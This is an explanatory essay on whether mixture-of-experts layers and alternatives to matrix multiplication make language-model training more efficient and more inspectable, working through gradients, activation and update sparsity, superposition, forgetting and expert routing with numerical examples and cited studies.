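# Whether mixture-of-experts and alternatives to matrix multiplication can make learning more efficient and more controllable

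## How a layer computes and learns, and what is claimed for changing it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training searches for weights that make the network's outputs correct. The weights are arranged in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. In the standard design, every layer is dense, meaning it uses all its weights on every input. A large language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text. If its layers are dense, it uses all its billions of weights both to continue a line of French verse and to close a bracket in a computer program, although the two tasks probably do not need the same ones.

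Two families of designs depart from the standard dense layer. A mixture of experts (MoE) divides a layer into many sub-networks, called experts, and uses a small learned router to pick a few of them for each input. MoE has become the dominant choice for very large language models (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026, *The Expert Strikes Back*). Other designs change the arithmetic, for example by building layers from logic gates or from weights that can only be −1, 0 or 1. Supporters of both families hope for more efficient learning. Some also hope for networks that people can separate into parts they can interpret, remove or control. Understanding why these two benefits might come together requires knowing what a dense layer does.

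### One layer, worked by hand

A layer with two inputs and two outputs has four weights, which form a 2-by-2 matrix. In this example, the matrix has first row (1, −2) and second row (3, 1), and the inputs are (2, 3). The layer first computes a matrix product by multiplying each row's weights by the corresponding inputs and adding the results. The first row gives 1×2 + (−2)×3 = −4, and the second gives 3×2 + 1×3 = 9. The layer then applies a nonlinearity, a simple function that acts on each number separately. A common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged, so the layer's output is (0, 9). Each output, together with its row of weights, is a neuron. Without the nonlinearity, stacking layers would be pointless, because two matrix products in a row equal one product with a single combined matrix.

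Suppose the second output should have been 5. Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, which here can be half the squared difference: ½ × (9 − 5)² = 8. The gradient of the loss is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. For each weight in the second row, it equals the error, 4, times the input that the weight multiplied, which gives 8 for the first weight and 12 for the second. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, the second row changes from (3, 1) to (2.92, 0.88), and the same input now gives 8.48, which is slightly closer to 5. Training repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

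The first row's weights do not change. ReLU has set the row's output to zero, and a tiny change in the weights would leave it at zero, so their gradient is zero too. On this example, half the weights contributed nothing to the output and were not updated, but the computer still multiplied by them. Many recent language models instead use a smoother function, Swish, which shrinks negative numbers without setting them to zero, so nearly every weight gets some update from nearly every example.

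### Where the weights are in a transformer

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector passes through a stack of blocks. In each block an attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and then a feedforward layer processes each token separately. Neither layer overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it:

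vector after the block = vector before it + attention output + feedforward output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It makes it easier to work out what a network computes, because the final vector is a sum of contributions and researchers can measure how much each layer added. But later layers use the earlier layers' output, so removing one contribution also changes the ones that come after it.

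The feedforward layer, as Herbst and colleagues write it, has three matrices. Two of them each multiply the token's vector. The layer applies Swish to one of the results, then multiplies the two lists together entry by entry. The numbers in the resulting list are the layer's neurons. The third matrix converts this list back to the length of the token's vector. In a typical model the list of neurons is four times as long as the token's vector, and on that assumption a worked example in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* puts about a quarter of the parameters in attention. Nearly all the rest are in the feedforward layers, which are the layers that experts usually replace.

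### What a weight costs

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. In the forward pass, the calculation from input to output, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOPs per weight per token. The backward pass, which calculates the gradients, needs two more products of the same size. One gives the gradient of the weights, and the other hands the error back to the layer before. That adds 4 FLOPs, for 6 in all, and yields a rule of thumb:

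training FLOPs ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

By this rule, training a dense model of 16 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 10²³ FLOPs, but the rule is rough. Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio* finds that a first layer's backward pass takes about as much compute as its forward pass, because there is no earlier layer to pass errors back to. When each update uses only a few examples, the backward pass can take three times as much compute as the forward pass, because updating the weights also takes compute. The rule also leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens. *How To Scale Your Model* finds that these dominate the compute only for long texts, beyond roughly 64,000 tokens in a model whose vectors have about 8,000 entries.

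In a dense model, the number of weights determines both how much the network can store and how much compute it uses per token, so doubling the weights doubles the compute. A mixture of experts separates the two, because its compute per token depends on its active parameters (those it uses on one token), while its total parameters can be many times more.

The time a computation takes depends on memory as well as FLOPs. A graphics processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and for much of neural-network arithmetic the fetching is the slow part. Large matrix products are an exception. When two square matrices double in width, the data to fetch grows fourfold and the arithmetic eightfold, so each number fetched is used in more calculations. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the example of its V100 chip, which can do about 139 FLOPs in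 the time it takes to load one byte. Multiplying an 8,192-by-8,192 weight matrix by the vectors of 128 tokens involves only 124 FLOPs per byte, so memory limits the speed. The figure falls below 1 with a single token and rises to 2,730 with 8,192 tokens, where arithmetic is the limit instead.

The chips are also better suited to dense matrix products than to other arithmetic. An H100, a later NVIDIA processor, reaches about 67 trillion FLOPs a second on its general-purpose units and about 989 trillion on the units that only do matrix products, according to the reference page *peak FLOPS*. The first figure is for 32-bit numbers and the second for 16-bit ones, so some of the fifteenfold gap comes from the number format. The processor works in blocks of fixed size, and in an example from NVIDIA, a matrix slightly too wide for the blocks needs 1.5 times the arithmetic for 0.39% more useful work.

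A method that skips half the multiplications may save no time if the skipped ones are scattered through the matrix. The skipping has to happen in large contiguous blocks, which is a good reason to group weights into experts instead of choosing them one by one. This reason concerns hardware and doesn't imply that a person will be able to understand what each expert does.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

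A dense layer can sometimes be understood neuron by neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A neuron that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which a small example can show.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is about chess". If each feature has its own direction in the space of neuron outputs, two neurons have room for two features at right angles. Three features can share the same two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart, with chess at (1, 0), French at (−0.5, 0.87) and cookery at (−0.5, −0.87). A feature is read by multiplying each neuron's output by the matching component of the feature's direction and adding the results. If only chess is present, the readings for chess, French and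 cookery are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, which leaves the correct answer. If chess and French are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. ReLU removes cookery, but chess and French are read at half their proper strength.

Whether the third feature is worth this interference depends on how often features appear in the same text. If each is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, about 1% of the texts that contain any of them contain two or more. If each is present in half of texts, half of all texts contain two or more. The neurons have also become hard to interpret, because the first gives −0.5 for both French and cookery, and the second responds to both with opposite signs.

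Trained networks do find such arrangements. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a long list of artificial features into a shorter list of numbers and then recover them. A purely linear network kept only the most important features, as many as it had dimensions. With a ReLU at the end, the network did the same while features were common, but packed in more as they became rarer, starting with the less important ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook, infers that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

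Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) point out in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* that features can be at right angles, and so not interfere, yet still not line up with the neurons. If two features that each align with one neuron are both rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which polysemantic neurons arise from noise, or from a training penalty that favours sparse activity. A design that reduces superposition may therefore still have neurons that are hard to read, so measuring superposition is not enough to establish readability.

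The packing also makes the connections between neurons harder to interpret. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes this as a central obstacle to moving from explaining one output to explaining the whole model.

Superposition affects both how efficient a model is and how legible it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) says that superposition lets a model represent more concepts with limited compute, and that building monosemantic models has proved difficult. But a dense network limits its number of neurons only because each one uses FLOPs on every token. Elhage and colleagues argue that if a network used FLOPs only for its active neurons, it could split a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones with no extra compute, and the pressure towards superposition would ease. They therefore expect mixtures of experts to show less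 superposition, which is a reasonable prediction, though it comes from toy models.

### Three goals, and the case in five premises

Efficiency means reaching the same loss with less compute, memory, data or energy. Saving one of these can require more of another, so a claim of efficiency is incomplete without a named resource. For example, a mixture of experts may need fewer FLOPs than a dense model of equal quality but more memory, because all its experts have to be stored.

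A part of a network is inspectable if we can describe what it does and check that description. The check is necessary because a plausible description can be wrong. Herbst and colleagues have one language model describe an expert from texts on which that expert is highly active, then have a second model test the description on texts the first model was not given.

Controllability means being able to change or remove one behaviour without changing the others. Being able to inspect a layer does not guarantee this. Researchers might correctly identify an expert that closes brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language), delete it, and find that the model still closes brackets because other experts can do it too. Control is also possible without inspection. If training could confine everything a model learns about a dangerous subject to one block of weights, an engineer could delete that block without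 knowing what any neuron in it did. Splitting a layer at random could save compute without making the layer inspectable or controllable.

The case for changing the dense layer, with all three benefits included, rests on five premises.

1. Most weights are unneeded for a given example. The idle ReLU neuron above is an easy case. In a large network with few exact zeros, "unneeded" has to mean that leaving the weights out would barely change the output or the learning.
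2. Skipping them saves real cost. The FLOPs avoided have to outweigh the work of choosing which weights to use, the traffic between processors and the inefficiency of smaller matrix products.
3. The resulting split follows meaningful lines. Ordinary training rewards a low loss and nothing else, so a division of labour could serve the network perfectly well and still make no sense to a person.
4. A meaningful split gives control. For this the part that carries a behaviour must have no understudies elsewhere in the network, and no second job of its own.
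5. Other computational primitives (the basic operations from which a layer is built) could do the same or better. Tables of stored outputs and logic gates are candidates.

Some of these premises could be true even if others are false. Companies adopt mixtures of experts mainly for computational efficiency, and their success supports the first two premises but isn't evidence for or against the next two. If safety or the law required someone to inspect a network, a meaningful split might be worth having even if it didn't reduce the computation needed for training. The premise about other primitives is harder to meet because today's processors devote most of their arithmetic to matrix products, so an operation that needs less computation in theory may run slower in practice.

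## Which weights a training example needs

"Unneeded" can mean at least four things when applied to a weight:

- The weight is inactive: on this input, its contribution to the output is exactly zero.
- The weight is negligible: removing it would hardly change the output for this input.
- The weight has no gradient, or almost none: a small change in it would not change the loss on this example.
- The weight is dead: no input ever needs it.

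Skipping inactive or negligible weights saves compute on one input, but only dead weights are safe to delete permanently. The gradient determines what the network learns from an example. Published figures for the share of weights that a task uses or changes range from 0.01% to over 99%, mostly because they measure different things.

### The gradient as an outer product

Let zᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … be the result of row i of a layer's matrix, before the nonlinearity. Changing the weight Wᵢⱼ by a small amount changes zᵢ by that amount times xⱼ. If δᵢ is how fast the loss changes as zᵢ changes, then by the chain rule

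gradient for Wᵢⱼ = δᵢ × xⱼ

The gradient for the whole matrix is a grid containing the product of every δ with every x. This is called an outer product and written δxᵀ. In the earlier worked example, the inputs were (2, 3) and the matrix's rows gave −4 and 9. The first δ is 0, because ReLU is flat for negative numbers, and the second is the error, 4, so the rows of the grid are (0, 0) and (8, 12).

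A weight's gradient is therefore zero exactly when its input is zero or the δ of its row is zero. When a ReLU neuron is inactive, the weights leading into it have a δ of zero, and the weights in the next matrix that multiply its output have an input of zero.

But a weight with no gradient may still be needed. If the first output should have been 1, the neuron's output of 0 is wrong, but ReLU's slope there is zero, so its weights get no gradient. If the second output should have been 9, which is what the layer produced, the error is zero and so is the gradient, but deleting that row's weights would make the output wrong.

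Swish multiplies z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns −4 into about −0.072, and its slope at −4 is about −0.053. If the first output should have been 1, its row now has a small but nonzero gradient of about (0.11, 0.17), roughly a seventieth of the second row's gradient.

Most current language models use the gated layer with three matrices, in which each neuron's output is Swish(g) × u and the first two matrices produce g and u. *Prox* (2026) calls this the most widely adopted gated layer and lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it. With g = −4, u = 0.5, inputs (2, 3) and an error signal of 1 on the neuron's output, the gradient is about (−0.14, −0.22) for the weights that produce u and about (−0.05, −0.08) for those that produce g. Either gradient would be exactly zero only if g or u took one particular value, or if the numbers were so small that the computer rounded them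 to zero. Almost no weight in these models is inactive, so it is more useful to count the weights whose gradients are negligible.

### How many neurons one token uses

The strongest evidence for idle weights comes from older models with ReLU. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) counted the nonzero neurons in the feedforward layers of T5-Base, a text model. Before training, about half the neurons were active on a given token, as one would expect from random weights. After training, the average was 2.7%, ranging from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest. In ViT-B16, an image model, the figure after training was 6.3%. Researchers call this low share of active neurons activation sparsity.

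Li and colleagues ran about 410,000 tokens through a trained T5 to check whether only a small set of neurons was ever active. In the first feedforward layer, every neuron was active at some point, but about 93.5% of them were active on fewer than a tenth of the tokens, and the least active one on about 0.001%. So different tokens used different neurons, as the first premise requires.

Li and colleagues also trained the image model on entirely random labels, and every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. Activity was sparse with random images too. They suspect that this sparsity comes from the dynamics of training rather than from structure in the data. If so, sparse activity is not evidence that the neurons a network uses at one time belong together in a way a person would recognise.

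Some models do have dead neurons. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examined Meta's OPT models on a large and varied collection of text. In some layers of the largest one studied, which has 66 billion weights, more than 70% of neurons never activated. Many of the neurons that did activate detected particular tokens or short sequences of tokens. Some of the inactive neurons may therefore not be dead, because they could detect sequences too rare to appear in the collection.

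In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how many small values can be set to zero in models without exact zeros. Their rule keeps the largest values in a list until they account for a chosen share of the total magnitude, and sets the rest to zero. If six neurons have outputs of 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the chosen share is 90%, the rule keeps the first three and drops the other three. They then looked for the highest proportion of zeros at which the model kept 99% of its accuracy. Dropping all the small values at once is a better test than removing them one at a time, because many negligible effects can add up to a large one.

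Across the Gemma3, Llama and Qwen2.5 families, larger models generally tolerated more zeros, but the tolerable proportion varied widely between tasks. In LLaDA-8B, a model that refines a whole text over several passes, Szatkowski and colleagues could zero 68% of neuron outputs on average, ranging from about 51% on one test of common sense to 83% on another. A conventional Llama model of the same size tolerated less. These proportions allow large savings in theory, but they are well below the 97% for T5-Base.

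Szatkowski and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts that uses 8 of its 128 experts per token in each layer. Its individual experts tolerated about as many zeros as dense models do, so even after the router skips fifteen sixteenths of a layer, much of the rest is negligible.

Activation sparsity is harder to use for saving time than to measure. Calculating the neurons' outputs takes more than two thirds of the layer's computation, so a program has done most of the work by the time it can identify which neurons it could have skipped. Engineers can instead train a small predictor to guess which neurons to skip, but this adds some computation and some errors. Szatkowski and colleagues put the speedups from activation sparsity at roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times.

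### Which changes a task needs

A different line of research asks which changes to the weights matter when a trained model learns something new. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, took RoBERTa-base, a small language model, and finetuned it (trained it further) on 13 tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They then built a hybrid for each task. A few weights got their finetuned values and all the others went back to their original ones:

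hybrid weight = finetuned value if selected, original value if not

They call this grafting. To choose the weights, they started with those that had changed most and adjusted the selection by gradient descent until the hybrid did well on the task. Fewer than 8,500 weights, at most 0.01% of the model, recovered over 95% of the finetuned accuracy. On film reviews, the hybrid scored 92.4%, against 92.3% for the fully finetuned model. On a harder task, judging whether a sentence answers a question, it scored 84.7% against 88.0%.

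The task needed the changes from fine-tuning in only 0.01% of the weights, but it still needed nearly all the other weights at their original values. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the unselected weights to zero instead, even a selection of 90% of the model failed without retraining.

The result also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. It held for plain gradient descent (SGD), but for AdamW, which most large transformers use, it held only when training included a penalty on the total movement of the weights. Finding the 8,500 weights also required a complete finetuning run, so grafting does not by itself reduce the compute needed for learning. Starting again from the original model and retraining only the selected weights did better than grafting on three of the four tasks compared and slightly worse on the fourth, but this also requires the full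 run first.

### Whether reinforcement learning changes few weights

Reinforcement learning seemed to produce the same sparsity at a much larger scale, without a special method. In reinforcement learning, a model typically generates its own answers, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. In supervised finetuning, the model learns to imitate answers from a dataset. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of weights had not changed. Supervised finetuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread over almost every matrix in the network.

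They also repeated two training runs, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models matched or beat the originals. For example, one scored 72.2% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the original.

These models store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by no more than 0.00001. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that a fixed tolerance is unreliable, because the spacing between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers grows with their size. A weight of 0.0001 could change by 5% and still count as unchanged. Requiring exact equality, Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised finetuning.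 Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged, but many of the figures were lower than those Mukherjee and colleagues reported.

Rounding also hides changes that training makes. Training software usually keeps a precise 32-bit copy of each weight and rounds it to 16 bits for the forward pass. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) calculate that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears in the rounding. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. A typical update in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, so it takes about 26 steps in the same direction to change the 16-bit value. In their experiments, about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% had the same 16-bit value afterward.

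In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the 32-bit and bfloat16 copies of the weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A single update changed over 99.4% of the 32-bit weights but only about 0.6% of the bfloat16 ones. In a coarser 8-bit format, the share that changed fell below 0.1%. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B, only 1.27% of the weights with a nonzero 32-bit update differed in the 16-bit copy. The share of weights that change in the lower-precision copy is useful to engineers who have to send updated models over a network, but it is a very poor measure of how many weights the learning involved.

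Precision isn't the full explanation either. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In the layer they examined, the weights that changed in both runs of a pair made up 55% to 60% of those that changed in either, against 37% to 47% expected by chance. They conclude that reinforcement learning favours certain regions of a trained network, and that rounding makes this preference look like sparsity. When they raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared. They also cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), in which the sparsity mostly disappeared with 32-bit weights, although performance was no better.

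The optimiser matters as much as the task. AdamW divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are. Two weights with steady gradients of 1 and 0.0001 therefore move by about the same amount, whereas under SGD the first moves 10,000 times further. A later paper, *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), replaced AdamW with SGD in reinforcement learning, and SGD changed less than 0.5% of the weights. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, AdamW changed about 9% of the weights and SGD about 0.01%, while their average scores were almost the same (55.6 and 55.8). A count of the weights a task changes is therefore meaningful only if the optimiser and number format are also given.

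### A batch needs nearly everything

All the activity measurements above are for single tokens, but training adds up the gradients from a whole batch before updating the weights, and a large language model's batch can hold millions of tokens. Each token's gradient is an outer product with only a few nonzero rows, but those rows differ between tokens, so almost every row of the sum is nonzero.

If every token activated a random 3% of the neurons in a layer, about 5% of the neurons would still be unused after 100 tokens, and about one in 10,000 after 300. Real neurons don't activate at random, and some are active very rarely. But even the least active neuron in the T5 layer that Li and colleagues examined, which was active on 0.001% of tokens, would be active about 40 times in a batch of 4 million tokens.

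A mixture-of-experts model still updates nearly all its experts in each training step. If a step uses 4 million tokens and each goes to 8 of 128 experts, the average expert receives 4,000,000 × 8 / 128 = 250,000 tokens. An expert would have to be chosen extremely rarely to receive none. Hu and colleagues checked for such experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B over ten consecutive transfers of new weights from the training process to the copy that generates answers. Even after rounding, 98% of the experts' weight matrices had changed every time, and fewer than 0.5% had never changed.

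Momentum spreads the updates further. Many optimisers move a weight not by its current gradient but by a running total of past ones:

new momentum = 0.9 × old momentum + current gradient

A weight with a gradient of 1 on one step and 0 afterward gets momentum of 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. The total is 10, so nine tenths of the weight's movement happens on steps where its gradient is zero. AdamW also uses a form of momentum, and it usually shrinks all weights slightly at every step, whether or not any token used them. Keeping certain weights fixed requires blocking the update itself, because a zero gradient isn't enough.

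The premise that most weights are unneeded holds quite well for a single token but fails for a batch. Skipping weights still saves compute, because the feedforward layers process each token separately, so operations skipped for one token stay skipped whatever the other tokens need. But memory has to hold the weights for the whole batch, and most of them must be fetched and updated at every step. This also makes learning harder to control, because French verse, LaTeX and everything else in the data update the same weights unless something keeps those updates separate.

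### The second cost of shared weights

Wasted compute is one cost of using the same weights for everything. The other is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. The outer product explains how it can happen. After one step of size η on input x, the row of weights with error signal δ changes by −ηδx. For some older input x′, the row's result therefore changes by

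−η × δ × (x · x′)

where x · x′ is the sum of the products of matching entries. In the worked example, the step on (2, 3) moved the second row from (3, 1) to (2.92, 0.88). For the input (1, 1) the row used to give 4 and now gives 3.8, although nothing in the training example concerned that input. For (3, −2) it gave 7 and still does, because the two inputs are at right angles and the sum is zero.

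In a given layer, an old input escapes the interference if it is at right angles to the new input, or nearly so, or if it doesn't use the row that changed. In ordinary training the batch mixes old and new material, so when an update makes the model worse at one kind of text, gradients from that text soon oppose the change. Training on new data alone lacks those opposing gradients. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) describes the sharing of parameters between old and new material as the basic problem, and proposes confining updates to a few weights that other text rarely uses.

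Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed that reinforcement learning preserves a model's old abilities better than supervised finetuning. When they trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, both methods reached similar accuracy on the new tasks, but scores on unrelated tests barely moved with reinforcement learning and fell clearly with supervised finetuning. Mukherjee and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that this might be because reinforcement learning changes fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues tested that explanation and found that neither the size nor the sparsity of the weight changes consistently predicted how much the model forgot.

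The KL divergence on the new task, which measures how far the model's output probabilities had moved from their original values, predicted forgetting better. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, and 96% in a small network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones after also learning to recognise clothing. For the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out the set of correct labels closest to the original network's outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

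This fits the formula above, which doesn't include the number of changed weights. One large change to a row that every input uses can do more damage than thousands of changes to rows that old inputs don't use. Updating fewer weights therefore protects what a network has already learned only if old inputs make little use of those weights.

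## Routing: how a mixture of experts chooses its weights

In a dense layer, most of the arithmetic has to be done before it is clear which neurons mattered for a token. A mixture of experts selects which weights to use before doing that arithmetic, so it can skip the others with little computation. However, the network has to learn how to make this selection, and gradient descent is not good at learning discrete choices.

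### One layer, step by step

A mixture-of-experts layer has N experts, each of them a small feedforward layer, and a router with one row of weights, rᵢ, for each expert i. The layer handles a token with vector x in four steps:

1. It multiplies each expert's router row by the token's vector to get the expert's score: zᵢ = rᵢ · x.
2. It turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, using a function called softmax: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … ), where exp(z) is e to the power z.
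3. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and drops the others. This is top-k routing.
4. It runs the k chosen experts and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a gate weight gᵢ: y = the sum of gᵢ × Eᵢ(x) over the chosen experts.

Designs differ in how they compute the gate weight. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) describes a standard layer that uses pᵢ unchanged. Other designs rescale the chosen values to add up to 1, which gives the same result as applying softmax to the chosen scores alone. Some replace softmax with the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps each score separately to a number between 0 and 1.

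Here is a layer with four experts and k = 2, for the token vector (2, 3), with rescaled gate weights:

| Expert | Router row | Score | Softmax | Gate weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 3 | (3, −2) | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.03 | 0 |

Suppose expert 1 produces (4, 0) for this token and expert 2 produces (0, 4). Experts 3 and 4 do not run, so the layer's output is 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 4) = (2.92, 1.08), which the block adds to the residual stream.

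### Which weights get a gradient

If the output should have been (4, 0), expert 1 was right and expert 2 made the combined output wrong. With half the squared error as the loss, the chain rule gives a gradient of −1.69 for the first score and +1.69 for the second. Each router row's gradient is its score's gradient times the token's vector, which gives (−3.4, −5.1) for row 1 and (3.4, 5.1) for row 2. After a gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.01, the same token would score 2.22 for expert 1 and 0.78 for expert 2, and expert 1's gate weight would rise from 0.73 to 0.81.

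The weights inside experts 1 and 2 get gradients too, scaled by their gate weights. Experts 3 and 4 contributed nothing to the output, so their weights and router rows get a gradient of zero.

If the layer used the plain softmax values as gate weights, the gradients for the router rows of experts 3 and 4 would not be zero. The scores of these two experts would appear in the denominator of p₁ and p₂, so the same error would give those scores small gradients of about 0.24 and 0.09. But these gradients would not depend on what experts 3 and 4 would have produced. They would reflect only how much weight the chosen experts should have had.

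Training changes a chosen expert's router row and input weights in related ways. Both receive the same input, so by the outer-product formula their updates are multiples of the same token vectors. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) call this geometric coupling in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*. They found that in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, higher router scores went with larger values inside the chosen expert, although the network calculates the two separately.

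They also removed the component along the router row from the chosen experts' inputs, while keeping the choice of experts and the gate weights fixed. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical comparison direction did. The direction the router uses to choose an expert therefore also carries information that the expert uses.

### How a few experts come to take all the traffic

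Suppose expert 3 would also have produced (4, 0). Choosing it instead of expert 2 would have eliminated the error, but the gradient doesn't show this because it measures only the effect of very small changes. Expert 3's score is 0, and raising it doesn't change the loss until it passes 1, when the router chooses expert 3 and the loss drops abruptly.

This leads to a feedback loop. All experts start with random weights, and some happen to get higher scores. These experts process more tokens and improve, and the gradient then raises their scores further. The others stay close to their starting weights, so a token sent to one of them gets a poor output, and the router learns to avoid that expert. Researchers call the end state routing collapse.

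Collapse wastes the parameters of the idle experts. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) adds that the busy experts become bottlenecks. Large models spread their experts over many processors, and *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) points out that the processors holding rarely chosen experts are underused. Even mild imbalance therefore slows computation, long before any expert stops learning.

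### Spreading the load

The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven traffic to the training loss:

balancing loss = N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … )

Here fᵢ is the share of all choices that went to expert i, and Pᵢ is its average softmax value over tokens. If every token had the scores in the example, experts 1 and 2 would each get half the choices, and the loss would be 4 × (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.24) = 1.76. A perfectly even split gives 1. The shares fᵢ are counts and have no gradient, but the Pᵢ do, and here the gradient lowers the scores of experts 1 and 2 and raises those of 3 and 4. This gives the unused experts' router rows a training signal, but it reflects only how much each expert is used, not whether it would have helped.

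The penalty can make the model worse. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, varied its strength and found that a weak penalty let routing collapse while a strong one clearly hurt the model's predictions. Ahrac and colleagues measured a side effect on the router by training two models with a billion parameters each, one with a balancing loss and one without. Because the loss updates every router row with a multiple of every token's vector, the rows drift towards a common direction. In the three layers examined, the rows' average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles) was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 without it.

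The model without the added loss used a method from Wang, Gao and colleagues, which gives each expert a bias bᵢ. The layer chooses the k experts with the highest score plus bias. After each batch, the training program compares the number of tokens each expert received with the average and changes its bias by a fixed amount u:

new bᵢ = old bᵢ + u if expert i received too few tokens, old bᵢ − u if too many

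With sigmoid scores, the experts in the example score 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. If expert 2 has been getting too many tokens and expert 3 too few, their biases might have reached −0.15 and +0.15. Their totals are then 0.58 and 0.65, so the layer picks experts 1 and 3. Expert 3's gate weight still comes from its original score of 0.50. The bias therefore affects which experts run but not how much each one counts, and it sends no gradient to the router. At the recommended u of 0.001, biases of this size take at least 150 batches to build up.

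In models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the busiest expert received on average 4% more tokens than its even share with this method. With the balancing loss, it received 72% more in the smaller model and 52% more in the larger one. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was only slightly lower with this method, at 9.50 instead of 9.56 in the smaller model and 7.92 instead of 7.97 in the larger one.

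Another way to get perfect balance is to let each expert pick a fixed number of tokens. Wang, Gao and colleagues object that an expert's decision to pick a token then depends on later tokens, which the model is supposed to predict. They calculate that in a nine-layer model with 16 experts and an average of two experts per token, these decisions could carry more than 50 bits of information per token about later text, enough to identify the next token.

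The effect of the balancing loss also depends on how many tokens it covers. Training programs often calculate it separately on each processor, over a small batch that may hold only a few documents, because this needs less communication. If those documents are all Python code, the loss spreads the code across every expert. A loss calculated over the whole batch from all the processors lets some experts receive mostly code, as long as others receive other kinds of text. Wang, Bhagia and Min needed the whole-batch version to train a model in which all the tokens of a document share a pool of experts, because the small-batch version had made training unstable.

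Large models now use several of these methods. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek-AI (2026) combines the bias method with a very weak balancing loss on each sequence, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. For Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Kimi (2026) replaced the step-by-step changes with quantile balancing. K3 uses 16 of 896 experts per token, so an even share for each expert is one token in 56. For each expert, the method finds the score that this share of tokens exceeds, which is a quantile, and uses it to adjust the selection without many small corrections. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds that exact quantiles over the whole batch work better than an average of each processor's own quantiles, but the evidence is a single run at one model size.

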